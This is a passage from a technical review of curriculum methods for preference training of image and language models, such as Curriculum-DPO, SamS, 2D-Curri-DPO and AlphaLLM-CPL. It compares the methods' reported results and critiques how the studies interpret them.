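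*Curriculum-DPO++* adds a second schedule, which gradually increases the model's trainable capacity. The argument is that a model with a lot of capacity may overfit to the easy pairs, while one with too little can't learn the hard ones. The method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose rank limits how complex the changes can be. For the LCM, one of the two image generators tested, the rank starts at 4 and doubles at each stage until it reaches 64. Training also starts with only the innermost layers of the network and adds outer layers as harder pairs are introduced. This growth follows the five-stage schedule, so it also ends after 1,600 of the 10,000 steps.

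### A filter inside the curriculum

In Curriculum-DPO, Croitoru and colleagues set a minimum difference in preference and exclude pairs below it. They argue that the generator could otherwise overfit to noise or to the reward model's biases. With 500 images per prompt, many neighbors in the ranking will have almost identical scores.

So one of the best-known curricula for preference pairs postpones the moderately hard pairs and permanently removes the hardest ones, which are near ties. Croitoru and colleagues describe a typical DPO setup as using all pairs with unequal scores, which would include those near ties. A gain over plain DPO might therefore come from the order, from removing the near ties, or from both.

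The size of the filter is also unclear, because the paper gives no value for the minimum difference and the last band in the published algorithm includes images only one place apart. The tests of individual settings vary the number of bands and the length of each stage, but not the minimum difference. *Curriculum-DPO++* keeps the minimum for the same reason and also gives no value for it.

The other three methods order the pairs without a minimum gap:

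| Method | Easy pairs | Return of easy pairs | Hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum-DPO | Scores far apart | Stay in the pool | Below the minimum gap, excluded |
| CLewR | Dissimilar translations | Every epoch | Last in each epoch |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | One good and one bad answer on request | No, one stage only | Last quarter of training |
| Hotel replies | Chosen reply much more probable | No restart described | Last |

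Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their hard pairs have the noisiest labels. They keep these pairs because the reward model will later have to judge difficult and unfamiliar answers, and training only on pairs with obvious contrasts would not prepare it for that.

### Image generators

Croitoru and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion and a latent consistency model (LCM), a faster generator derived from it. They trained each for three separate goals: matching the prompt, making attractive images, and scoring well with a model that predicts human preferences. The table gives results on simple prompts about 45 animals, averaged over three runs, together with those of the successor method.

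| Generator and goal | Untrained | Plain DPO | Curriculum-DPO | Curriculum-DPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM, prompt match | 0.724 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| LCM, attractiveness | 6.05 | 6.47 | 6.64 | 6.71 |
| LCM, predicted preference | 0.2912 | 0.2990 | 0.3237 | 0.3241 |
| Stable Diffusion, prompt match | 0.680 | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.774 |
| Stable Diffusion, attractiveness | 5.52 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.83 |
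| Stable Diffusion, predicted preference | 0.2784 | 0.2827 | 0.2856 | 0.3325 |

Curriculum-DPO beat plain DPO in every row, and on a second set of 200 more varied prompts. Some margins are small. On Stable Diffusion, a reinforcement-learning method called DDPO nearly matched Curriculum-DPO on attractiveness and predicted preference. The same reward models ranked the training images and scored the results, so the higher scores may partly reflect the generator fitting quirks of those models.

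Nine collaborators, friends and relatives of the research team rated images from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The average score for matching the prompt rose from 2.85 with plain DPO to 3.44 with Curriculum-DPO on the LCM, and from 2.82 to 3.18 on Stable Diffusion. The average score for attractiveness rose from 2.78 to 3.01 on the LCM and from 2.91 to 3.66 on Stable Diffusion. However, Stable Diffusion had scored 3.51 before preference training, so most of its difference comes from plain DPO making the images less attractive.

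Curriculum-DPO's advantage over plain DPO was smaller when there were fewer images to rank. On the 200 varied prompts, it led by 0.14 points on attractiveness with 500 LCM images per prompt, but by only 0.04 with five. A schedule may also help less in language-model training, where datasets often have four or fewer answers per prompt and so provide only a few pairs.

The largest improvement from *Curriculum-DPO++* is in Stable Diffusion's predicted preference score, which rose from 0.2856 to 0.3325. That gain is more than six times the one Curriculum-DPO made over the untrained model. In a separate test on attractiveness, Curriculum-DPO alone scored 5.71. Adding the growing rank raised the score to 5.74, adding the growing set of layers instead raised it to 5.80, and adding both raised it to 5.88.

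However, some of the gain could come from different settings rather than the growing model. The two papers report identical Curriculum-DPO scores on these prompts, but the original paper lists a learning rate six times higher than the newer paper does. The final rank for Stable Diffusion is also 16 in the new method and 8 in the old one, although the newer paper describes the ranks as matching.

The pairs built by blanking out prompts gave mixed results. Without a reward model to rank the images, the older schedule raised Stable Diffusion's prompt match on the animal prompts from 0.680 to 0.746, a large part of its gain with a reward model. The LCM did not improve on the same test.

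### Translation gains depend on the loss

Dragomir and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to translate between English and six Romance languages. They tried three losses. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages the model from making the chosen response less probable. CPO drops the reference model and uses the trained model's own probabilities. ARPO modifies CPO to penalize a rejected translation less when it resembles the chosen one, so the loss itself already treats hard pairs differently.

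The next table compares Gemma2-9B with and without CLewR. BLEU measures overlap with a correct translation, and GPT-5.1 rated accuracy and fluency in a separate test.

| Loss | BLEU, from English | BLEU, into English | GPT-5.1, from English | GPT-5.1, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | 23.3 → 22.4 | 33.2 → 31.9 | 84.3 → 83.7 | 92.6 → 92.5 |
| CPO | 33.5 → 36.2 | 36.4 → 40.3 | 85.4 → 88.0 | 92.1 → 94.0 |
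| ARPO | 35.4 → 36.6 | 37.7 → 40.4 | 88.8 → 88.5 | 94.2 → 94.4 |

With CPO, both measures improve. With ARPO, BLEU rises by 1 to 3 points but the GPT-5.1 measure barely changes, so the new translations may be closer to the reference wording without being much better. With DPOP, neither measure improves.

Across all the models and losses, CLewR improved results by a statistically significant amount in 13 of 20 configurations, made no significant difference in four, and worsened results in three. Two tests of translation between English and Chinese with a modified ARPO loss also showed gains. These tests used a version of CLewR that sorts by the difference in log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of length.

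The weak DPOP result matters because most other work on ordering preference pairs uses DPO. Dragomir and colleagues suggest that subtracting the reference model's margin weakens DPOP's training signal. This explanation is doubtful, since the DPO loss gives more weight to pairs with smaller margins. The DPOP scores for Gemma2-9B also had standard deviations of 1.4 to 4.2 BLEU points between runs, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

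They also compared CLewR with Curri-DPO, using DPOP for both. CLewR had significantly better COMET scores on two of the three models, but on Llama3.1-8B, Curri-DPO had a higher BLEU score for translation from English (32.5 vs. 30.9). Their version of Curri-DPO kept the reference model fixed, so the comparison does not cover the full method, which updates it.

GemmaX2-9B had already been trained for translation, so it received only one epoch, which reduces CLewR to a single sorted pass without restarts. The results were mixed. With ARPO, BLEU fell from 38.5 to 37.8 when translating from English and rose from 40.5 to 41.5 when translating into English. The difference from the general models may come from the missing restarts or from a specialized model having less left to learn.

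### Reward models trained in four stages

In Curriculum-RLAIF, the order affects the chat model only indirectly. Lin and colleagues first train a reward model with the staged pairs, then use it to train the chat model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the base model on 1,000 prompts. These are the win rates for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over five runs:

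| Pairs for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hard pairs, conventional training | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Only easy pairs | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Only hard pairs, sorted by margin | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Mixed pairs, sorted by margin | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Mixed pairs, Curriculum-RLAIF stages | 93% | 95% | 92% |

"Hard" here means that both answers came from the model without special instructions, though some of those pairs will still have a clear winner. "Margin" is the difference between the reward model's own scores for the two answers. At each stage, Lin and colleagues selected the remaining pairs with the widest margins.

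Curriculum-RLAIF beat conventional training by 5 to 7 points on this model, 7 to 9 points on Gemma-1-2B, and about 4 to 5 points on Qwen2.5-32B, where conventional training already had win rates of at least 90%. The reward models improved too. For LLaMA-3-8B, agreement with human labels rose from 71% to 77% on harmlessness, from 76% to 81% on helpfulness, and from 82% to 89% on summaries.

Curriculum-RLAIF also did less damage to the model's general abilities. Conventional training lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.2% to 66.8%, while the score after Curriculum-RLAIF was 68.3%.

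The easy pairs alone produced the lowest win rates in the table, even though they have the widest contrasts, which suggests that selecting for clear labels can go too far. A reward model trained only to tell sympathetic answers from insulting ones may have trouble ranking two polite answers.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the mixture of pairs. When Lin and colleagues still sorted by margin but replaced the hard pairs with the mixed set, win rates rose by 2 to 5 points. On the mixed set, sorting by margin and using the prepared stages gave similar results, and each did better on at least one task. The prepared stages take less compute because the reward model doesn't have to score the remaining pairs again during training. Lin and colleagues also ran the stages in reverse and in shuffled order, which tests the effect of the sequence more directly than the comparison with conventional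 training.

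## The case for letting the model's progress set the order

Most of the schedules described so far rank the pairs only once, before training. But the model changes as it trains, and a pair it could not separate at the start may be trivial a thousand updates later. A schedule built on old scores could then waste updates on pairs that have become easy, or introduce others too early. Several groups therefore use the model's current state to set part of the order, some checking it between stages or epochs and others at every update.

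### How quickly a ranking goes stale

The most direct measurement comes from math problems rather than preference pairs. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a 1.5B model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tracked 1,495 grade-school problems through the run, collecting 32 answers to each at every checkpoint. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%.

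The problems stayed in mostly the same order, with a correlation of 0.81 between their first and last ranks, where 1 would mean an identical order. Difficulty bands were much less stable. Of the 270 problems that the model initially solved between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time, only 56 were still in that range at the end. Some of this movement is noise. If a problem's true success rate is 50%, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rates measured from two sets of 32 answers will differ by at least 12.5 percentage points.

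An old ranking may therefore be good enough for a schedule that only sorts examples by difficulty, but a schedule that targets a particular level of difficulty needs fresh scores. The final accuracies fit this. Ordinary training reached 64.4%, sorting the problems once reached 65.2%, and a staged schedule that kept re-measuring difficulty reached 65.9%, so sorting once captured about half of the gain. When the staged schedule moved on to problems the model solved only 12.5% to 37.5% of the time, accuracy fell to 64.1%.

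The evidence on preference pairs is more limited. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked the DPO loss of 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that their relative difficulty shifted. This shows that difficulty changes, but not how long a ranking of 60,000 pairs remains useful.

### A grid with two kinds of difficulty

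Li and Zhang (2025), in *2D-Curri-DPO*, instead object that existing curricula rely on the reward gap, which doesn't measure how hard the prompt is. "Solve 2x + 5 = 15" and "Prove Goldbach's Conjecture" might yield pairs with the same gap, although the second prompt is far harder. Their revised version, *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning* (2026), adds a schedule that adapts to the model.

They score each pair on two measures. The first, pairwise distinguishability, is the reward gap. For the second, prompt complexity, they have the SFT model answer the prompt ten times and compute each answer's perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model predicts the answer poorly. The complexity score is the standard deviation of the ten perplexities. The idea is that a model's answers vary more when the prompt is difficult for it.

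In a sample of 1,000 prompts, this score correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of complexity and only 0.31 with prompt length. It seems to capture some real complexity, but answers can vary for other reasons. A request for a short poem could get ten very different answers without being hard for the model.

Li and Zhang then divide the pairs into thirds on each measure, which gives a grid of nine cells. On UltraFeedback, each cell has between 6,400 and 7,800 pairs. Li and Zhang try four fixed paths through the grid. In the table, the first digit of a cell's label is its rank for prompt complexity and the second is its rank for the reward gap, with 1 the easiest and 3 the hardest. Cell 31, for example, contains complex prompts with clearly different responses.

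| Path | Order of the cells |
|---|---|
| Complexity first | 11, 12, 13, 21, 22, 23, 31, 32, 33 |
| Gap first | 11, 21, 31, 12, 22, 32, 13, 23, 33 |
| Diagonal, simpler prompts first | 11, 12, 21, 13, 22, 31, 23, 32, 33 |
| Diagonal, wider gaps first | 11, 21, 12, 31, 22, 13, 32, 23, 33 |

The diagonal paths add the two ranks and start with the lowest total. They differ only in how they break ties.

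Li and Zhang add pairs from the previous cell, equal to 20% of the new cell's size, to soften the change between stages. A cell of 7,200 pairs would get another 1,440, so about one pair in six would be a repeat.

They also replace the reference model with the current model during training, whenever the estimated KL divergence between the two passes 0.05. Curri-DPO instead replaces it after every stage. KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model, as the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the trained model's own outputs. To save compute, the estimate reuses log-probabilities from the DPO loss. Those are for responses in the dataset rather than new outputs from the model, so the estimate is only a rough proxy for the true divergence.

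### Letting the model choose the next cell

The self-paced version keeps the grid but not the fixed path. After each stage, the program measures the DPO loss on held-out pairs from every cell that the model has not yet trained on. It compares these losses with those from one stage earlier and picks the cell where the loss fell most:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{k,m} = \mathcal{L}^{(t-1)}_{\text{val}}(C_{k,m}) - \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{val}}(C_{k,m})$$

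Here $C_{k,m}$ is the cell with complexity rank $k$ and gap rank $m$, and $t$ is the stage that has just ended. Suppose the loss went from 0.66 to 0.58 on one cell, from 0.68 to 0.65 on another, and from 0.69 to 0.70 on a third. The model would train on the first cell next. This rule selects the cell whose loss is falling fastest, whereas Kumar and colleagues' original self-paced method selected examples with a low current loss.

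The model has not trained on any of these cells, so a falling loss on one of them means that training on other cells is helping. That cell may be one the model is ready to learn, as Li and Zhang intend, or it may be the one that least needs separate training.

Updating the reference model complicates the measurement because it returns the DPO loss on every pair to 0.69. If an update falls between two measurements, the loss will appear to rise most on the cells where the model had made the most progress. The published formula does not correct for this.

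The rule also only partly fixes stale rankings, because it can reorder the nine cells but can't move a pair out of the cell it was assigned before training. If one pair has become easy and the others in its cell have not, the model still trains on them together.

*GEAR (2025)*, a study of how models form hypotheses, likewise adapts to groups instead of individual pairs. Its curriculum adjusts the weights of three types of preference pair, which concern output format, consistency and the diversity of hypotheses, according to measured learning progress. The argument for using groups is that adapting to individual examples takes a lot of compute.

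### Results on the grid

Li and Zhang trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on OpenAssistant, with five runs of each method. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Training | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench | UltraFeedback: Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2 | OpenAssistant: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 8.15 | 35.2% | 28.6% | 30.5% |
| Complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9% | 29.3% | 30.8% |
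| Gap only | 8.28 | 38.5% | 32.1% | 33.2% |
| Complexity first | 8.35 | 39.2% | 33.0% | 34.5% |
| Gap first | 8.32 | 38.8% | 32.6% | 34.0% |
| Diagonal, simpler prompts first | 8.42 | 40.5% | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| Diagonal, wider gaps first | 8.48 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Self-paced | 8.52 | 41.8% | 35.6% | 36.5% |

On Arena-Hard, sorting UltraFeedback by gap alone added 3.3 points to plain DPO, and the best fixed path on the grid added another 2.7. Self-pacing added only 0.6 more, less than the standard deviation between runs. All the curricula used the KL rule for updating the reference model, but a control with randomly filled stages used it too and did worse than plain DPO.

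The self-paced schedule still has a practical advantage, because nobody has to choose a fixed path for each dataset. The best fixed path was different for the two datasets, and self-pacing matched or slightly beat it on both.

On UltraFeedback, the self-paced schedule found an order close to the diagonal path with wider gaps first. Li and Zhang report a Kendall's tau of 0.82, a measure of agreement between two orderings that equals 1 when they are identical. With nine cells, about three of the 36 pairs of cells came in the opposite order. Li and Zhang take this agreement as a sign that their hand-designed path was already near-optimal.

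However, the fixed paths make that interpretation doubtful. The gap-first path has a tau of 0.89 with the same diagonal path, because only two swaps of neighboring cells separate them. But it scored 2.4 points lower on Arena-Hard, while the other diagonal path, which reverses five pairs of cells, scored only 0.7 lower. Either small changes in the order have large effects, or something other than the order contributes to these differences. Either way, a tau of 0.82 is weak evidence of how well a path will work.

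Other settings mattered about as much as the choice of path. Without the carried-over pairs, the best fixed path's Arena-Hard score dropped from 41.2% to 39.8%. With a KL threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the score dropped to 39.2%.

For Llama-3-70B, Li and Zhang tested only a fixed path, the diagonal one with wider gaps first. It scored 53.2% on Arena-Hard, 2.4 points above the gap-only curriculum (50.8%) and 4.7 points above plain DPO (48.5%). They report these gains as absolute improvements of 4.7% and 9.7%, but those figures are relative. The gains on Arena-Hard are also smaller than the 8B model's 2.7 and 6.0 points, although Li and Zhang describe the 70B model's gains as slightly larger.

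Three annotators also compared answers to 300 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the same fixed path to plain DPO in 58.3% of comparisons and preferred plain DPO in 27.0%. The split against the gap-only curriculum was 51.7% to 32.3%. Li and Zhang say they excluded ties, but each pair of figures adds up to only about 85%, so the totals appear to include ties. Without them, the win rates would be about 68% and 62%. These results support using two measures of difficulty but don't test self-pacing.

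### The gradient-variance argument

Li and Zhang also give a mathematical reason for using both measures. Each update averages the gradients of a small batch of pairs, and if these vary a lot, the update is noisy. Apart from the constant $\beta$, the DPO gradient for one pair is the product of the weight $w = \sigma(-m)$ and a direction $g$, the bracketed term in the gradient formula. If $w$ and $g$ are independent, the variance of the product splits into two parts:

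$$\text{Var}[wg] = \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\text{Var}[g] + \mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]\,\text{Var}[w]$$

Li and Zhang publish a lower bound of this form. They argue that complex prompts produce more varied directions, which increases the first part, and that small reward gaps produce more varied weights, which increases the second. If so, sorting by gap would reduce only the second part. Starting with simple prompts and wide gaps would reduce both, and both would then increase gradually along the diagonal paths.

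The split is correct if the independence assumption holds, but the support for that assumption is weak. Li and Zhang point out that prompt complexity and the reward gap are only weakly correlated (0.12) on UltraFeedback. Those scores are computed before training, whereas the weight and the direction depend on the same two responses and the same model, so they could be related even if the scores are not.

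The reward gap is also only loosely related to the weights. All the weights start equal, so their variance is zero whatever the gaps are. If half the pairs later reach a margin of 2 and the other half −2, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and their variance is about 0.14. Replacing the reference model then returns the variance to zero. The KL rule therefore keeps removing the part of the variance that sorting by gap is supposed to control.

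Li and Zhang's table of supporting measurements does not settle the question, because they never define its column labels. They use raw scores when discussing gradients, so "low" distinguishability would mean a near tie, and the argument implies high variance for near ties. But they use ranks in their grid, where a low number means a clear pair, and the argument implies low variance for clear pairs. The measurements therefore support the argument under one reading and contradict it under the other. Even with clear labels, the table would show only how noisy the updates are, and less noise does not guarantee a better final model.

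### Choosing pairs within each batch

SamS, a method from Huang and colleagues, adapts much more often. At every update, it draws 64 pairs and trains the model on only 32 of them. It treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks from a set of options and learns from the payoff of its earlier picks. A small network, the scheduler, chooses the pairs using the language model's internal activations for each one, so its input changes as the model changes.

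Each update has four steps:

1. The language model computes the DPO loss on all 64 pairs.
2. The program uses these losses to work out the payoff of the previous choice, and updates the scheduler.
3. The scheduler predicts a payoff for each of the 64 pairs. A second network estimates the error in each prediction and can raise the score of pairs that the scheduler knows little about.
4. The language model trains on the 32 pairs with the highest scores.

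Half of the payoff formula scores the batch as a whole. It compares the losses on one batch with those on the next, each measured before the model trains on that batch. If the losses on the next batch are lower, the previous choice gets credit. Every pair in a batch gets the same credit, so this half doesn't show which pairs helped.

The other half scores pairs individually. A pair scores higher if its implicit reward margin is large and if the model assigns the chosen response a low probability. Within each batch, SamS therefore favors pairs that are easy by margin, a deliberate choice by Huang and colleagues to avoid ambiguous or mislabeled pairs. The selection depends on both the model's progress and this built-in preference for clear pairs.

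SamS does not revisit rejected pairs within the same pass through the data, so in a single-epoch run it is a filter that adapts during training rather than a schedule that postpones difficult pairs.

To test the method, Huang and colleagues had each model write five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the length-controlled figure first and the raw figure second:

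| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.1% / 14.7% | 26.0% / 25.3% |
| DPO, all pairs | 26.8% / 24.9% | 40.3% / 37.9% |
| DPO, random half of each batch | 25.2% / 23.8% | 37.5% / 36.2% |
| DPO with SamS | 33.6% / 36.2% | 42.2% / 40.5% |

A random half of each batch did slightly worse than the full data, so the gain comes from which pairs SamS keeps. The improvement was large for Mistral-7B and modest for Llama-3-8B. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 11.3 points over plain DPO, but its length-controlled rate rose by only 6.8, which suggests its answers became longer. The payoff formula may encourage longer answers because it uses the total log-probability of the chosen response, so long chosen responses look more uncertain and score higher.

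SamS was also less sensitive to wrong labels. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of human preferences after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 20% of the pairs. The swaps lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 64% to about 58% with plain DPO, and from 67% to about 64% with SamS. With clean labels, keeping 75% of each batch gave 68%, slightly better than keeping half, but keeping a quarter gave 63%, a little below plain DPO.

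A comparison with Gao and colleagues' method tests adaptation more directly, because that method ranks the pairs only once, by validation loss, and keeps the easiest half. On Llama-3-8B, its length-controlled win rate was 41.7%, almost the same as the 42.2% for SamS. Adaptation saved a lot of time but did not produce a clearly better model. SamS took 2.4 hours in total, hardly more than plain DPO, while the fixed selection spent about 6 hours on its scoring models before training could begin.

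Huang and colleagues got the best result by combining the two methods. They first kept the easiest half of the dataset and then had SamS choose 75% of each batch, which raised the length-controlled win rate to 46.5%. The combination should have added little if both methods removed the same bad pairs, so a fixed ranking and the model's current state seem to contain different information.

### Ranking the pairs again after each epoch

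*Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) combines a fixed measure and a changing one in a single score. Its method, AlphaLLM-CPL, trains a model on its own attempts at math problems. A tree search explores many possible solutions, and a value network estimates how promising each step is. Two complete solutions can form a preference pair, as can two alternative next steps from the same point, if their estimated values are far enough apart.

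Before each epoch, the program gives every pair the score

$$w_g = r_g + \alpha\, p_g$$

where $r_g$ is the reward gap and $p_g$ is the current model's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. The program rescales both to between 0 and 1 before adding them. The reward gap never changes, but the second term does, so the order can be different in each epoch. Pairs with the highest scores come first.

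The program takes the top pair from every problem, then the second, and so on, because sorting the whole list could put all the pairs from one problem together. Curri-DPO's rounds work in much the same way.

Wang and colleagues compared this with training on the same pairs in shuffled order. The accuracies for Llama-2 and Mistral are on grade-school problems, and those for Llama-3 are on harder competition problems.

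| Model | Before preference training | Shuffled, epoch 1 | Shuffled, epoch 2 | AlphaLLM-CPL, epoch 1 | AlphaLLM-CPL, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5% | 32.4% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.7% | 54.8% | 53.6% | 55.8% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 33.1% |

The shuffled runs got slightly worse in the second epoch, while the ordered runs kept improving. Re-ranking can only matter from the second epoch on, so any effect should appear then. But the ordered runs used a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower in the second epoch than in the first, and the paper lists no separate rates for the shuffled runs. If the shuffled runs kept the higher rate, that could explain part of their decline.

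A further test on Mistral-7B compared the two parts of the score and found that ordering by the fixed reward gap alone worked better than ordering by the model's log-probabilities alone. Combining them worked best at $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives the reward gap twice the weight. At $\alpha = 1$, the combination was no better than the reward gap alone. The model's state is therefore useful here for correcting a fixed ranking rather than replacing it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fixed measure should carry more weight because the value network is a more accurate measure of solution quality than the model's own probabilities.

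### When random choice does as well

The evidence least favorable to this approach comes from online DPO, in which the model writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that first picks the prompts on which the current model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest implicit reward margins. The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

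The adaptive method gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs for harmlessness. Under one judge, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points. With adaptive selection, its average score barely changed. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

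The selection criteria are almost the same as in SamS, which also rewards uncertainty and wide margins. The data may explain the different results. SamS selects from a fixed dataset, where it can avoid bad pairs, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage shrinks when the pairs are higher quality. In online training, the responses come from the current model, and Oh and colleagues suggest that this already makes a random sample informative. They tested only one selection rule, though, and did not try an easy-to-hard schedule.

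## The case for dropping the hardest pairs

Curriculum-DPO and SamS leave out some of the hardest pairs as part of a larger method, while Gao and colleagues make leaving them out their main point. They argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model, that training on them makes the model worse even when the labels are right, and that larger models can handle more of them. If so, an easy-to-hard schedule should stop before it reaches the hardest pairs. The evidence that hard pairs do harm is stronger than the evidence that they do so because they are too difficult for the model.

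### How late the model learns a pair

The basic measure in this work is the learned step, the point in a training run after which the model keeps the chosen response ahead of the rejected one by a set amount. If $m_t$ is a pair's implicit reward margin after $t$ updates, then

$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\}$$

with $\delta = 0.4$. At that margin, the DPO loss is 0.51 and the model gives the label a probability of about 60%. If a pair's margin passes 0.4 at update 200, dips below it at 350 and recovers for good at 360, the learned step is about 360. A pair that never gets there receives the number of the last update. Gao and colleagues compute this only for pairs outside the training data, because the learned step of a training pair would depend on when the model happened to see it.

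They followed 300 of these held-out UltraFeedback pairs through 40 runs, training each of four models (2 to 9 billion parameters) on ten different samples of the data. The models learned the pairs in a very consistent order. Pairs learned late in one run tended to be learned late in the others, even with a different model.

The learned step takes a lot of compute, since someone has to test the model after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore use the validation loss as a cheaper substitute:

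$$\text{VL} = -\log\sigma(\hat m)$$

Here $\hat m$ is the pair's margin under a scoring model that did not train on it. Three random splits of the data into halves give six scoring models, one trained on each half, so every pair has three such margins and three losses. The pair's validation loss is the average of the three losses. For example, margins of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 give losses of 0.37, 0.44 and 0.64, so the validation loss is 0.48.

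On each of the four models, the average learned step and the average validation loss correlated at about 0.93. A high correlation is unsurprising, because both are computed from the same margin in models trained the same way. A pair whose margin passes 0.4 early will usually have a wide margin at the end. Averaging over several runs also raises the correlation by removing much of the noise. The correlation justifies using the measure that takes less compute, but it isn't independent evidence that either one measures difficulty.

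A consistent learning order doesn't show why some pairs are learned late. Suppose a few pairs have swapped labels. The rest of the data teaches the model to favor better answers, so the swapped pairs will be learned last in every run and with every model, just as truly difficult pairs would.

Validation loss also differs from the reward gap. Gao and colleagues used validation loss to sort pairs into three difficulty levels, then compared their response lengths, their GPT-4 ratings and their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative score gaps, but the groups overlapped so much that none of these measures could replace validation loss. Many of the pairs they want to drop are therefore not near ties according to a judge.

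### Win rates that rise and then fall

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained each of four SFT models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for one pass through the data, sorted from lowest validation loss to highest. The two datasets were UltraFeedback and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller set of about 7,000 pairs known for its quality. They tested each model at checkpoints during training. They used ArmoRM to compare the models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

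The win rate rose as training moved through the easy pairs and fell once it reached the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Gao and colleagues kept only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback and the easiest 60% of the Argilla set.

The fall could simply reflect what the model saw last. To check this, Gao and colleagues also trained on only the easy portion in shuffled order. These runs also beat shuffled training on the full data and did about as well as the sorted runs had on the same pairs, so most of the benefit seems to come from leaving out the hard pairs. The comparison was fairly strict, because they tuned the learning rate for shuffled training on all the pairs and reused it for the other runs.

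Gao and colleagues note that the hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which contains known labeling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla set. This difference suggests that bad labels cause at least part of the harm.

### Wrong labels, forgetting and the learning rate

Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations for the fall, all on Mistral-7B with the Argilla data.

To test for wrong labels, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs. If most of those labels had been wrong, the swap would have corrected them, but the win rate fell. This result rules out only the possibility that most of the labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the swap would leave 70% wrong, and if the labels were no better than coin tosses, it would make no difference.

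A more selective correction on UltraFeedback is better evidence. Flipping only the labels that looked wrong based on ArmoRM's scores raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to just 15.4% on Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.1% on Llama-3-8B. Label smoothing, set to assume that each label has a 60% chance of being right, did no better. But a reward model can miss errors, and correcting a label is not the same as dropping the pair, because a near tie teaches very little whichever response is labeled as better.

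Another possible cause was forgetting, since the hard pairs might come from a different kind of data and make the model lose what it learned from the easy ones. Gao and colleagues mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch of a sorted run to keep the model seeing examples from the whole dataset. This didn't help, which makes forgetting an unlikely cause. But the result doesn't show whether the problem is noisy pairs or pairs that are too hard, because the batches still contained both.

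Finally, they raised and lowered the learning rate. Neither change reduced the fall or delayed it.

They conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, but they have not fully ruled out label noise.

### What the hard pairs look like

The published examples show why it is hard to choose between these explanations. Gao and colleagues print three pairs from each of three points in Mistral-7B's ranking of the Argilla data.

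In the three easiest pairs, the chosen response is a plain answer and the rejected one is written like an excited toddler talking, with giggles and bounces, so any model could learn to tell them apart.

The next three pairs come from around the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance starts to decline. Gao and colleagues consider the labels correct. The tasks are adding an 8-digit and a 15-digit number, deciding whether one statement about cheerleaders follows from another, and translating Japanese into Filipino. A 7B model may well lack the skills to see why the chosen answer is better, so these pairs fit the capacity explanation.

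The three hardest pairs fit it less well. One prompt asks the model to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response only punctuates the line, while the chosen one also adds a paragraph about fjords and glaciers. Another prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected response is "Yes", and the chosen one discusses passports in the same childish voice without picking any of the options. Gao and colleagues describe both pairs as mislabeled.

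The easiest pairs therefore teach the model to avoid the childish voice, while one of the hardest pairs rewards it. A larger model wouldn't resolve this contradiction. The hardest pairs seem to include some that require more skill and some that conflict with the rest of the data, but nine examples are too few to estimate how common each kind is.

### Larger models and the fitted parabolas

The most direct test of capacity compares models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the sorted Argilla data, running each size ten times. They plotted the win rate against the share of the data used so far, fitted a parabola to the points and took its peak as the best share. The peaks were at 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

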